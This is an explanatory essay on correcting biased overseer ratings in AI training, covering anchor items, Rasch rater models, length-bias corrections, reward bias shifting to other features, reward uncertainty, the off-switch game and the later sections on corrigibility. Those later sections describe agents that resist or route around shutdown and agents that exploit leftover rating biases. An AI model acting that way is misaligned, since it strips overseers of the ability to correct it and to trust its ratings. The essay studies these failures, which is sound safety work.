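The reference scores must also be free of bias. If they contain only noise of average size σ, Ghasemi and Crowley show that a rater with a bias above 2σ will lose influence, but one with a smaller bias may keep it. For the agent with the report, a σ of 1 could leave an offset of 2 points, enough for it to send reports that it estimates are probably flawed. If the reference scores share the majority's bias, the method will give more influence to the biased raters.

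An overseer who overrates sending the report and one who values prompt delivery can give identical ratings. Any method that uses only the ratings must then reach the same conclusion about both, so it will be wrong about at least one. To tell them apart, a developer needs either an assumption about how overseers make mistakes or independent evidence, such as a few items whose true value is already known.

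## Calibrating the ratings

To calibrate ratings, a developer estimates the overseer's bias by comparing the ratings with an outside standard, then removes that bias. The fewer cases whose true value the developer knows, the more they have to assume about how the overseer goes wrong. Any bias that these assumptions rule out stays in the ratings.

### Anchor items

The most direct method is to have the overseer rate anchor items, which are cases whose true value the developer already knows. For the agent with the report, these could be past decisions about reports that somebody has since checked thoroughly. The developer averages the error for each kind of action,

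b̂(a) = average of (rating − true value) over the anchors for action a

and subtracts the result from every later rating of that action. The method requires no theory of why the overseer errs.

Noise makes the estimate inexact. If the noise again has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error with 100 anchors for an action is 2/√100 = 0.2. The agent compares two actions whose offsets are estimated separately, so the standard error of the offset difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. An error of that size would move the threshold for sending the report from 0.5 to about 0.48 or 0.52.

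Whether this is precise enough depends on the gap between the actions. If the report has a 40% chance of being sound, holding it is 1.2 points better than sending it, a gap of more than four standard errors, so the corrected ratings will almost certainly favour holding. At 48%, holding is only 0.24 points better, and there is about a one-in-five chance that the corrected ratings favour sending. To make the standard error half the gap, the developer needs 32/gap² anchors for each action, which is 23 for a gap of 1.2 and 556 for a gap of 0.24. The extra anchors may not be worth buying, since choosing the worse of two nearly equal actions does little harm.

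An average error is also correct only for the mix of cases among the anchors. Suppose the overseer overrates sending by 4 points if the report is sound and rates it correctly if the report is flawed. Without correction, the agent sends when the probability of soundness exceeds 0.375. If half the anchors are sound reports, the average error is 2, and subtracting it happens to restore the threshold of 0.5. If 80% are sound, the average error is 3.2 and subtracting it raises the threshold to 0.575, so the agent holds too many reports. The developer can avoid this by correcting sound and flawed reports separately, but this takes twice as many anchors and works only if the overseer knows which kind of report it is rating.

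The subtraction does not remove two other biases. If the supposedly known values are wrong in the same direction as the ratings, the error they share remains. The overseer may also rate anchors differently from ordinary cases, especially if nothing depends on the anchors.

Kusterer and Sliwka (2022) found a large difference of this kind in *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*. They hired 780 people online to type out text from 100 hard-to-read images, and hired others as supervisors to estimate the percentage each worker got right. The table covers the supervisors who saw one of the worker's ten pages. Where the rating set the worker's pay, the researchers paid the worker 2 cents per point.

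| Rating sets the worker's pay | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Average performance | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| No | Yes | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Yes | No | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 42.4 | 46.7 |

Supervisors showed no significant leniency when their ratings had no consequences. Ratings rose by 8.3 points when they set pay, even though supervisor and worker were strangers. The increase was about the same whether the supervisor had seen good or poor work, so it behaved like an offset. Surprisingly, supervisors who were more generous in a separate test were not consistently more lenient, but they spent longer on the task and tended to rate more accurately.

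A developer who tested these supervisors on anchors that affected nobody's pay would have found almost no bias to correct. Anchors therefore need to appear to have the same consequences as ordinary cases, and it helps if raters cannot tell the two apart. Paying supervisors for accuracy roughly halved their leniency, but calculating the payment requires knowing the true performance.

### Strict and lenient raters

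A developer without known values can still estimate how raters differ from one another. The simplest model is

rating = item quality + rater effect + noise

where the rater effect is negative for a severe rater and positive for a lenient one. The inputs are the ratings and a record of who gave them. The developer finds the qualities and rater effects that fit best, then subtracts each rater's effect from that rater's scores.

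This works only if raters score some of the same items. Suppose rater A gives report 1 an 8 and rater B gives report 2 a 6. Report 1 may be better, or A may be more lenient. If both also rate report 3, and A gives it a 7 while B gives it a 4, B appears to be 3 points stricter. On A's scale, report 2 would have scored 9, ahead of report 1's 8. A single shared report is weak evidence, because with the same noise as before, the estimated difference between the raters has a standard error of 2.8. With 100 shared reports, the standard error falls to 0.28. Raters A and C can also be compared without sharing any reports, as long as each shares some with B.

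Many rating scales have only a few categories, and the step from 4 to 5 may be harder to earn than the step from 2 to 3. The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician John Linacre introduced in 1989, deals with this by predicting the odds of one score against the next. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to people and language models that rate summaries from 1 to 5:

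ln [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ(c) is the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. Each extra unit of severity divides the odds of a score of c + 1 rather than c by about 2.7, for every summary. Because the model works with odds, it can account for lenient raters' scores bunching at the top of the scale. Subtracting points from those scores would give wrong results.

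None of these models removes a bias that all the raters share. If every rater overrates sending by 7 points, the bias causes no disagreement between them, so the model adds the 7 points to its estimate of the quality of every report the agent sent. Anchors that everyone rates would solve this, since they link the raters and also supply an outside standard.

Bias also remains after calibration if a rater is lenient about some things and strict about others. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that many-facet Rasch models usually assume that a rater's severity is the same for every subject and does not depend on the order in which the rater sees them. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the Rasch model to labels for hate speech, recommends treating a poor fit as information about the raters or the items rather than adjusting the model until it fits.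 For a developer, a poor fit may be the first sign that some raters favour particular kinds of action.

### Scores or rankings

These corrections can do harm when the model is wrong or there is little data. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, the programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who found adjusting for reviewers "significantly harmful". A common response is to discard the scores and keep only each reviewer's ranking, since a strict reviewer and a lenient one may still rank papers in the same order.

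Wang and Shah proved that keeping only each reviewer's ranking can throw away useful information. They let each reviewer turn true values into scores by any rule that gives better papers higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score a different paper, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has compared the papers, so there is no ranking to use, and even the simple model with one effect per reviewer has too many unknowns.

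Suppose two papers are worth 6 and 5, one reviewer is accurate, and the other adds 3 points. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 9 and 5. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, it scores 8 and the better one scores 6. Choosing the higher score is right only half the time, no better than guessing. But the gap between the scores is 4 points when that choice is right and only 2 when it is wrong.

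The correct gap is always the larger one. Write f and g for the two reviewers' scoring rules, and let the papers be worth x and y, with x greater than y. Depending on who gets which paper, the better paper leads by f(x) − g(y) or by g(x) − f(y). These add up to

[f(x) − f(y)] + [g(x) − g(y)]

which is positive because both rules give better papers higher scores. If one lead is negative, the other must be positive and larger.

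Wang and Shah use this by choosing the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises with the gap, such as

½ · [1 + gap/(1 + gap)]

In the example, this random rule picks the better paper 90% of the time under one assignment and 17% under the other, an average of about 53%. They prove that a random rule of this kind beats guessing for every possible pair of reviewers, and that no rule that always gives the same answer to the same scores can.

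The gain from calibration is small, and it depends on the assumption that each reviewer's scores rise with true value. An overseer breaks that assumption by giving 7 for sending a flawed report, which has a true value of 0, and 6 for holding it, which has a true value of 6. Calibration can correct for reviewers who use the scale differently, but not for one who prefers the wrong action.

### Pass-fail judges

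Some overseers report only whether the agent succeeded. Such a judge can wrongly pass a failure or wrongly fail a success. The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that it passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it passes. The pass rate that a developer observes mixes the two:

observed rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

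Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the judge passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures, and passes 62% of all attempts, the true success rate is (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6. The developer needs a set of attempts with known results to estimate the pass rates for successes and failures. The division also magnifies any noise in the overall pass rate, by a factor of about 1.4 here and by a factor of 10 for a judge whose pass rates for successes and failures differ by only 0.1.

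This correction makes no difference to an agent that only compares success rates, provided the judge's error rates are the same for every action. The pass rate is then 0.2 + 0.7 × the true success rate, so the action that succeeds most often also passes most often. The correction matters if the agent weighs success against something else. An extra 10 percentage points of real success raises the pass rate by only 7, so an agent trained on uncorrected verdicts would reject an action with that improvement if it carried an extra penalty of 0.08, even though the real gain is 0.10.

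If the judge's error rates differ by action, applying the same correction to every action can lead the agent to choose the wrong one. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and the judge makes the errors above. Action B succeeds 50% of the time, but its failures look finished, so the judge passes half of them and 90% of its successes. The judge then passes 62% of attempts with A and 70% with B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 0.6 for A and 0.71 for B, so the agent chooses B. Using B's own false-positive rate gives (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5, B's true success rate.

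Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used the pass-fail correction in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. Their agent operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model judges whether the agent has finished the task, based on the instruction and the final screenshot. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks for three operating systems and set aside a third of them, with labelled results, to estimate the judge's error rates on each system.

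The researchers then applied the formula to individual verdicts. With the error rates above, a pass earns (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 and a fail earns (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −0.29. On average, a real success earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 and a real failure earns 0.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
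| One model for all systems, corrected verdicts | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One model per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One model per system, corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction improved all six comparisons, by an average of 5.1 percentage points with separate models and 1.6 with a single one. The reason is unclear, because Sumyk and Kosovan used the same error rates for every action on a given system, and they acknowledge that rescaling rewards in this way has no effect on the training method in expectation. The correction may have helped by changing the size of the training steps. Chance may also account for some of the gain, since they report no error bars. Training on the judge's uncorrected verdicts already beat no training in every column.

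The study doesn't test the more dangerous case, in which error rates differ by action. A judge given only the final screenshot may well err more on some actions than others, since some failed attempts leave a more convincing screen.

### Correcting for length

A developer who suspects that one measurable feature is distorting the ratings can estimate its effect statistically. Length was the first such feature to receive much attention. In the crudest correction, the developer guesses a fixed amount to subtract from the rating for each character.

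Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated the effect instead. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline chatbot. The researchers fitted the judge's choices with three terms,

P(chatbot preferred) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

and then set the length term to zero, to predict how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Before the correction, one version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's ranking of chatbots also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

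Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length term in their regression to prevent people from gaming the correction. Without the limit, a developer could shorten the answers that a chatbot was going to get wrong anyway, so that the regression attributed the losses to length.

Later that year, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied a similar idea to reward models. They assume that

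score = true score + bias(length)

and estimate the bias at each length from the average score of answers of about that length, giving the closest ones most weight. Subtracting it needs no retraining and no new human judgements, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, accuracy on a standard benchmark rose by an average of 3.11 points.

Huang and colleagues calibrate the ratings without an outside standard by assuming that long answers are on average no better than short ones. If long answers score 7 on average and short ones 5, their method treats the whole 2-point difference as bias. If 1 of those points reflects more useful content, the corrected scores underrate long answers by 1 point. The method also doesn't remove biases unrelated to length.

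*Reward Bias Substitution* retested this method and found that its success depended on the measure used. Over all prompts together, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt, and on that comparison the four strongest reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, picking the highest-scoring answer was 3.6 percentage points less accurate for one model after the correction.

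More recent methods compare answers that differ in length but not in correctness. *One Bias After Another* records a reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, for concise and wordy versions of correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that represents wordiness. The correction removes this direction from the activations h of every answer:

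h′ = h − (p · h) p

The researchers then picked the best of 64 answers to each question in a set of school mathematics problems. The correlation between score and length within questions fell from 0.076 to 0.007, averaged over five reward models, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On a general benchmark, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also works on reward models that penalise length.

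Each of five reward models was tested on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, but with a wrong suggestion from the user added. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction that represented agreement could not reduce this error without other losses, such as making the models less willing to agree with users who were right.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* retrained reward models on pairs of answers constructed to differ in length, vagueness or jargon. The models' skew towards length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for human judges, and their skew towards jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. Scores on a general benchmark fell by about 0.9%. This retraining removes errors that the reward model has added, but if people also overrate length or jargon, a reward model that matched human ratings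 perfectly would keep that bias.

### Giving less weight to doubtful judgements

Some biases can't be tracked with a simple measure such as length. For instance, a person who thinks a detailed story is more probable than a vague one makes a mistake that depends on what the story says. A developer who can recognise such judgements may be able to give them less weight without knowing how many points the bias shifts the ratings.

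The usual model of comparisons can include a rationality level κ, which says how closely people's choices follow the underlying scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(κ · [r(y) − r(y′)])

The papers on this subject write β for κ. With κ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With κ = 0.1, people choose an answer that scores 1 point higher only 52% of the time, compared with 73% when κ = 1, so each choice is much weaker evidence about the scores.

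*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to set this level. Ghosal and colleagues fitted it for different types of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, while other researchers let it vary with the annotator or with how hard the comparison seemed. These methods are better suited to noise than to bias. A rater who always chooses the flattering answer is consistent, so fitting κ to that rater's choices would give a high value and increase the rater's influence.

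Horter and colleagues set κ separately for each judgement. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the level is

κ = σ(k · (θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which κ falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a judgement with D = 0.2 gets a level of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05.

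A short calculation shows when this can reverse a biased majority. Suppose m people choose the biased answer for each one who chooses the correct answer, and let Δ be the correct answer's lead in score. Training maximises

m · ln σ(−κ₁Δ) + ln σ(κ₂Δ)

where κ₁ is the level for biased choices and κ₂ is the level for correct ones. At Δ = 0, the slope of this expression is (κ₂ − mκ₁)/2. The expression has a single peak, so the correct answer ends up ahead only if κ₂ is more than m times κ₁. A single level for all choices cannot achieve this when the majority is biased, however low it is, and neither can a level that depends only on the question. Either one merely stretches or shrinks the scores.

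The experimental results fit this calculation. The researchers took about 29,000 test questions designed to expose 29 cognitive biases. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated raters chose the biased answer at different rates. An untrained model answered 42.4% correctly.

| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct after training, one level for all | Correct after training, separate levels |
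|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The researchers also tried lower fixed levels and random levels with three biased choices for each correct one, and the model still learned to give the biased answer almost every time. Weighting the judgements separately did not significantly change the model's accuracy on an unrelated test of truthfulness.

The result depends on how well the language model recognises bias. For the 21 biases that it identified more than 85% of the time, training with separate levels raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with training at a fixed level. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Training with separate levels would therefore not correct an error that the language model shares with the raters.

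The method also uses known answers. The researchers needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the language model had the direction backwards, and they chose k and θ by how well the result separated correct choices from biased ones. Real raters may be harder to correct than simulated ones, because their mistakes do not come in pairs with one correct and one typically biased answer.

### When the agent's behaviour changes

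The main objection to calibration is that developers estimate the correction on one set of actions, and the agent then learns to take others. Suppose a developer finds that the overseer overrates sending by 7 points and subtracts them. During training, the agent learns to send the report with a confident summary, which adds no value but raises the rating by another 2 points. If the developer counts this as sending, an offset of 2 remains and the agent sends reports with only a one-in-three chance of being sound. If the software treats it as a new action with no correction, the full offset of 9 remains and the agent always sends.

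Training tends to move the agent towards whatever the corrected ratings still overrate. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrated this in a small language model trained with a penalty on long answers. As the penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have concluded that the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the fall in accuracy. The penalty may have discouraged cautious qualifications because they make answers longer.

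Overcorrecting a bias can also push an agent in the opposite direction. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the reward came from a critic, a program that scores answers, and its scores favoured short ones. Training on the uncorrected scores shortened the answers by 35%. Training with the full correction lengthened them by 34%, until they reached the maximum length allowed.

More anchors of the original kind would not solve the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the test includes the true value of every answer. The proof keeps the answers, their values and the correction the same, and changes only the starting model. Training multiplies that model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so the same corrected scores lead different starting models to different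 behaviour, some better than before and some worse. None of the 30 published corrections that the paper surveys came with enough evidence to rule out a shifted bias.

Developers can recalibrate the ratings repeatedly. After each round of training, they collect examples of the agent's new behaviour, establish the true value of a sample of them, re-estimate the bias in the ratings and continue training. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, comparing agents trained with and without recalibration shows the effect of the correction if developers measure true value and track other features that training might exploit. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing with two different starting models. Without these checks, a bias that has shifted to another feature may carry over from one round to the next.

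Every round needs new anchors. With 100 for each action in each state, the agent with the report needs 400 per round, or 4,000 for ten rounds, and each new kind of action adds another 200 per round. The developer also has to notice the new actions. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a feature that the corrected scores overrate by 0.5. With a penalty of β = 0.1, one round of training multiplies the odds of an answer having that feature by 148, so 1.5% of answers then have it. A sample of 100 answers has a 77% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer misses the feature and trains for another round, 69% of answers will have it.

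Stronger penalties give the developer more chances to notice the feature. At β = 0.5, it takes five rounds to increase the odds as much as one round does at β = 0.1. Sampling 100 answers after each round gives about a 90% chance of finding the feature by the end of the fifth, but requires five sets of anchors instead of one.

The anchors that matter most, those for new actions, are also the hardest to obtain. A developer can collect known values for familiar actions from past records, but someone has to find out how good a new action is. If the agent proposes an unfamiliar treatment for a disease, that may take years of trials.

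## Making the agent uncertain about the reward

A developer who can't measure a bias in time can still build an agent that allows for one. The agent treats ratings as evidence about the true value and assigns a probability to each of several candidate rewards, which are possible rules for the true value. How much this helps depends on what the agent can do about its uncertainty.

### Acting on the average

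Let q(i) be the probability of candidate reward i, and let Vᵢ(a,s) be the value it gives to action a in state s. If the agent is neutral about risk and cannot learn anything more before it acts, the expected value of an action is

Σ q(i) · Σ P(s) · Vᵢ(a,s) = Σ P(s) · [Σ q(i) · Vᵢ(a,s)]

The part in square brackets is the average of the candidate rewards. The agent therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain of that average.

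In the earlier example, the overseer rates sending a report at 17 if it is sound and 7 if it is flawed, and holding it at 4 if it is sound and 6 if it is flawed. Suppose the agent thinks the ratings for sending are equally likely to include an offset of 7 or no offset. The expected true value of sending is then 13.5 for a sound report (the average of 10 and 17) and 3.5 for a flawed one (the average of 0 and 7). If p is the agent's probability that the report is sound, it sends when 10p + 3.5 is greater than 6 − 2p, or when p exceeds about 0.21. An agent that took the ratings literally would send every report, whatever the value of p. At p = 0.3, finding out whether the report is sound is worth 1.75 points to the uncertain agent and nothing to the literal one.

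However, the developer could have produced the same behaviour by subtracting 3.5 points from every rating of sending and leaving the agent certain. The improvement comes from the corrected average, which depends on the probability the agent gives to the offset of 7. If that probability is q, the agent's threshold is (7q − 1)/12, so it still sends every report when q is below one in seven. An agent that thinks the overseer is equally likely to overrate or underrate sending by 7 points also sends every report, because its average correction is zero.

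An agent that gives the candidates even odds also makes some error whichever one is true. If the offset is 7, half of it remains, and the agent loses up to 3.5 points on reports just above its threshold. If the overseer is unbiased and simply values prompt delivery, the agent wrongly holds some reports and loses up to 3.5 points on those just below the threshold.

### The value of an audit

Doubt is more useful if the agent can resolve it before acting. Suppose an audit would reveal the offset. At p = 0.3, sending is worth 6.5 on average and holding is worth 5.4, so the agent would send without an audit. If the audit shows an offset of 7, sending is worth 3, so the agent holds for 5.4. If it shows no offset, the agent sends for 10. With the audit, the agent expects 0.5 × 5.4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.7, so the audit is worth 1.2 points.

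| Probability that the report is sound | Choice without an audit | Expected value without | Expected value with | Value of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Hold | 5.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | Hold | 5.6 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | Send | 6.5 | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | Send | 7.5 | 8.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | Send | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

The audit is worth most near the agent's threshold, where it is most likely to prevent a serious mistake. When p is 0.5 or higher, sending is the right choice with either offset, so the audit is worth nothing. The audit is also worth less to an agent that is more confident in the ratings. At p = 0.3, it is worth 0.24 points to an agent that gives the offset only a 10% chance. If the same offset affects many reports, one audit can improve all those decisions. For 100 reports with p = 0.3, it is worth 120 points to an agent that gives the offset even odds.

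The audit has to use an outside standard, because both candidates predict the same ratings from this overseer.

### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for an agent to decide which parts of its reward to doubt. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to cross only grass and dirt and never considers lava. The robot should therefore trust her reward on grass and dirt but not on lava.

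Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let U(r,V) be the average true value of the behaviour that stated reward r produces there, if the true reward is V. Then

P(r | V) = exp(κ · U(r,V)) / Z(V)

where κ says how reliably the designer chooses a good reward. Z(V) is the sum of exp(κ · U(r′,V)) over every reward r′ that she could have stated, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate:

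P(V | r) ∝ P(V) · exp(κ · U(r,V)) / Z(V)

Adding 10 points to a candidate's score for every course of events multiplies the numerator and Z(V) by the same factor, so the candidate becomes no more probable. If two candidates differ only in how they score lava, they give the same U to every stated reward in an environment without lava, so the formula leaves their relative odds as they were before Alice wrote anything.

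A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still cross it. Suppose crossing saves time worth 2 points, and the lava is worth −10, 0 or 10 points with equal probability. Crossing is then worth 2 points on average, so a risk-neutral robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot averse to risk. It samples some candidate rewards, finds each route's lowest score under them, and chooses the route where that score is highest. Crossing could score −8, while going round scores 0, so the robot goes round.

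The experiments used small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove into the lava, while the uncertain, risk-averse robot avoided it. In another test, two sensors agreed about every square during training but disagreed about some squares afterwards. The uncertain robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

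The researchers also removed the terrain labels and gave the robot 50 numerical readings per square. The method still worked well when Alice's reward was a formula fitted to those readings. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward used those labels. Inferring a formula on the raw readings that matched the behaviour she wanted was then harder, and the robot also had to work out how uncertain to be about that formula.

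Planning for the worst case also brings back the problem of the zero point. At p = 0.3, the agent with the report values sending at 3 or 10, depending on the offset, and holding at 5.4. The worst case for sending is 3, so the agent holds. Now suppose the developer describes the same doubt as a possible 7-point underrating of holding. Sending is then worth 10 for certain, and holding is worth 12.4 or 5.4. The gaps between the actions are the same, but the worst case for sending is now 10, so the agent sends. A risk-neutral agent would make the same choice under both descriptions.

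Hadfield-Menell and colleagues address this by measuring every candidate reward against a common reference point. The average behaviour in the training environment worked best in their tests, although they expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. Caution can still make an agent miss good outcomes, because a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

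The method helps most where the designer overlooked something, but it assumes that she made no consistent mistake about the situations she did consider. If Alice overrated dirt paths in the training environment, the robot would infer that she likes dirt paths. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left consistent bias to future work.

### The off-switch game

An uncertain agent may also have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot has three options. It can act at once, which is worth U to a human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Only the human knows U.

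Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational human allows the action only when U is positive. The incentive is then

Δ = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)])

The expected gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good gains by waiting, as long as the delay itself does no harm.

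The agent with the report faces this game, with holding in place of switching off. At p = 0.3, sending is 2.4 points worse than holding if the offset is 7 and 4.6 points better if there is no offset. The two cases are equally likely, so sending at once gains an average of 1.1 points over holding. Waiting for a rational overseer gains 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3 points, so the incentive to wait is 1.2 points. This equals the value of the audit, because the overseer's decision reveals which offset is true.

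People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/T))

A higher T means more random decisions. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

The slope π′(U) shows how strongly the human's permission depends on the value of the action. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait when the first term is larger, which is likely if it is very unsure and the human judges well. A counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what to do and the toddler does not.

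The table applies the model to the agent with the report at p = 0.3. Sending at once is worth 1.1 points more than holding.

| Overseer | Allows sending when it is better | Allows sending when it is worse | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 2.3 |
| Errs sometimes (T = 2) | 91% | 23% | 1.8 |
| Errs often (T = 10) | 61% | 44% | 0.9 |
| Decides by the original ratings | 100% | 100% | 1.1 |

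The agent waits for the first two overseers and ignores the third. The fourth overseer always allows sending, because the ratings favour sending with or without the offset. The agent therefore gains nothing by asking and would send at once to avoid even a small delay. If the agent mistook this overseer for one who never errs, it would ask, receive permission and conclude that there was no offset.

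Making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The loss from extra uncertainty was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the truth is not among the candidates

The off-switch game result holds only if the robot's beliefs about the reward are sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how the result fails when those beliefs are unsound. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is a theory of agents that serve a human whose reward they have to infer.

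In Carey's basic game, a hidden number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so it gains 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the agent believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The human can tell the agent the value of θ, but the faulty agent then expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action and prefers it in both cases. The case where θ is 1 and the agent is faulty has a probability of 5% and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other cases can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the human does better not to use the agent.

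Offering the agent a shutdown action worth 0 does not help, because the faulty agent expects to do better by continuing. A switch that the agent cannot refuse helps because the human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9. But if another route avoids the place where the switch works, the faulty agent takes that route.

Carey also considered rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward equal to what it would have earned by continuing works only if avoiding the off switch would lower the agent's total reward. If avoiding the switch would raise that total even slightly, the agent avoids it. Carey therefore argued for safeguards that depend on one small, verified part of the program instead of on a correct reward and correct prior beliefs. *Human Control* (2023)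 likewise notes that inaccurate prior beliefs can prevent instructions from correcting important errors in these agents.

A wrong assumption about raters can have a similar effect without any programming error. Suppose an agent uses ratings to estimate how much better sending is than holding at p = 0.3. The true difference is −2.4, but the ratings average 4.6 because of the offset. If the agent assumes the raters are unbiased, its estimate converges to 4.6. More ratings make it more certain of this wrong estimate, and it soon assigns almost no value to an audit.

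An agent that allows for an unknown shared offset remains uncertain about the true answer. Suppose it starts with a standard deviation of 10 for the true answer and 5 for the offset, both centred on zero. However many ratings it collects, its estimate of the true answer stays near 3.7, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. It would still send the report if it had to choose immediately, but an audit that revealed the true answer would be worth about 0.5 points to it. This uncertainty comes from the assumption about the offset, which the developer must supply.

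### Fully updated deference

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about whether an uncertain agent would keep accepting correction. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, supports building agents that are uncertain about human preferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objects that such an agent will defer to people only until it has learned what it can from them.

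For example, suppose an agent considers three candidate rewards equally likely. For each one, it can produce an outcome worth 10 under that reward and 0 under the other two. People know which reward is correct and could achieve 6 without the agent. If the agent has to guess now, it expects 3.3, so it prefers to let people shut it down. But it would do better by staying on, watching people until it knows the correct reward, and then producing the outcome worth 10. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown from the beginning.

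That would be good for people if the agent learned the correct reward. The danger arises when the correct reward is not among its candidates. Suppose the overseer overrates sending by 7 points, but the agent considers only offsets of 0 and 3. If evidence leads it to settle on 3, an offset of 4 remains, so it sends reports with only a one-in-six chance of being sound. When the overseer objects, the agent interprets the objection using the same two candidates.

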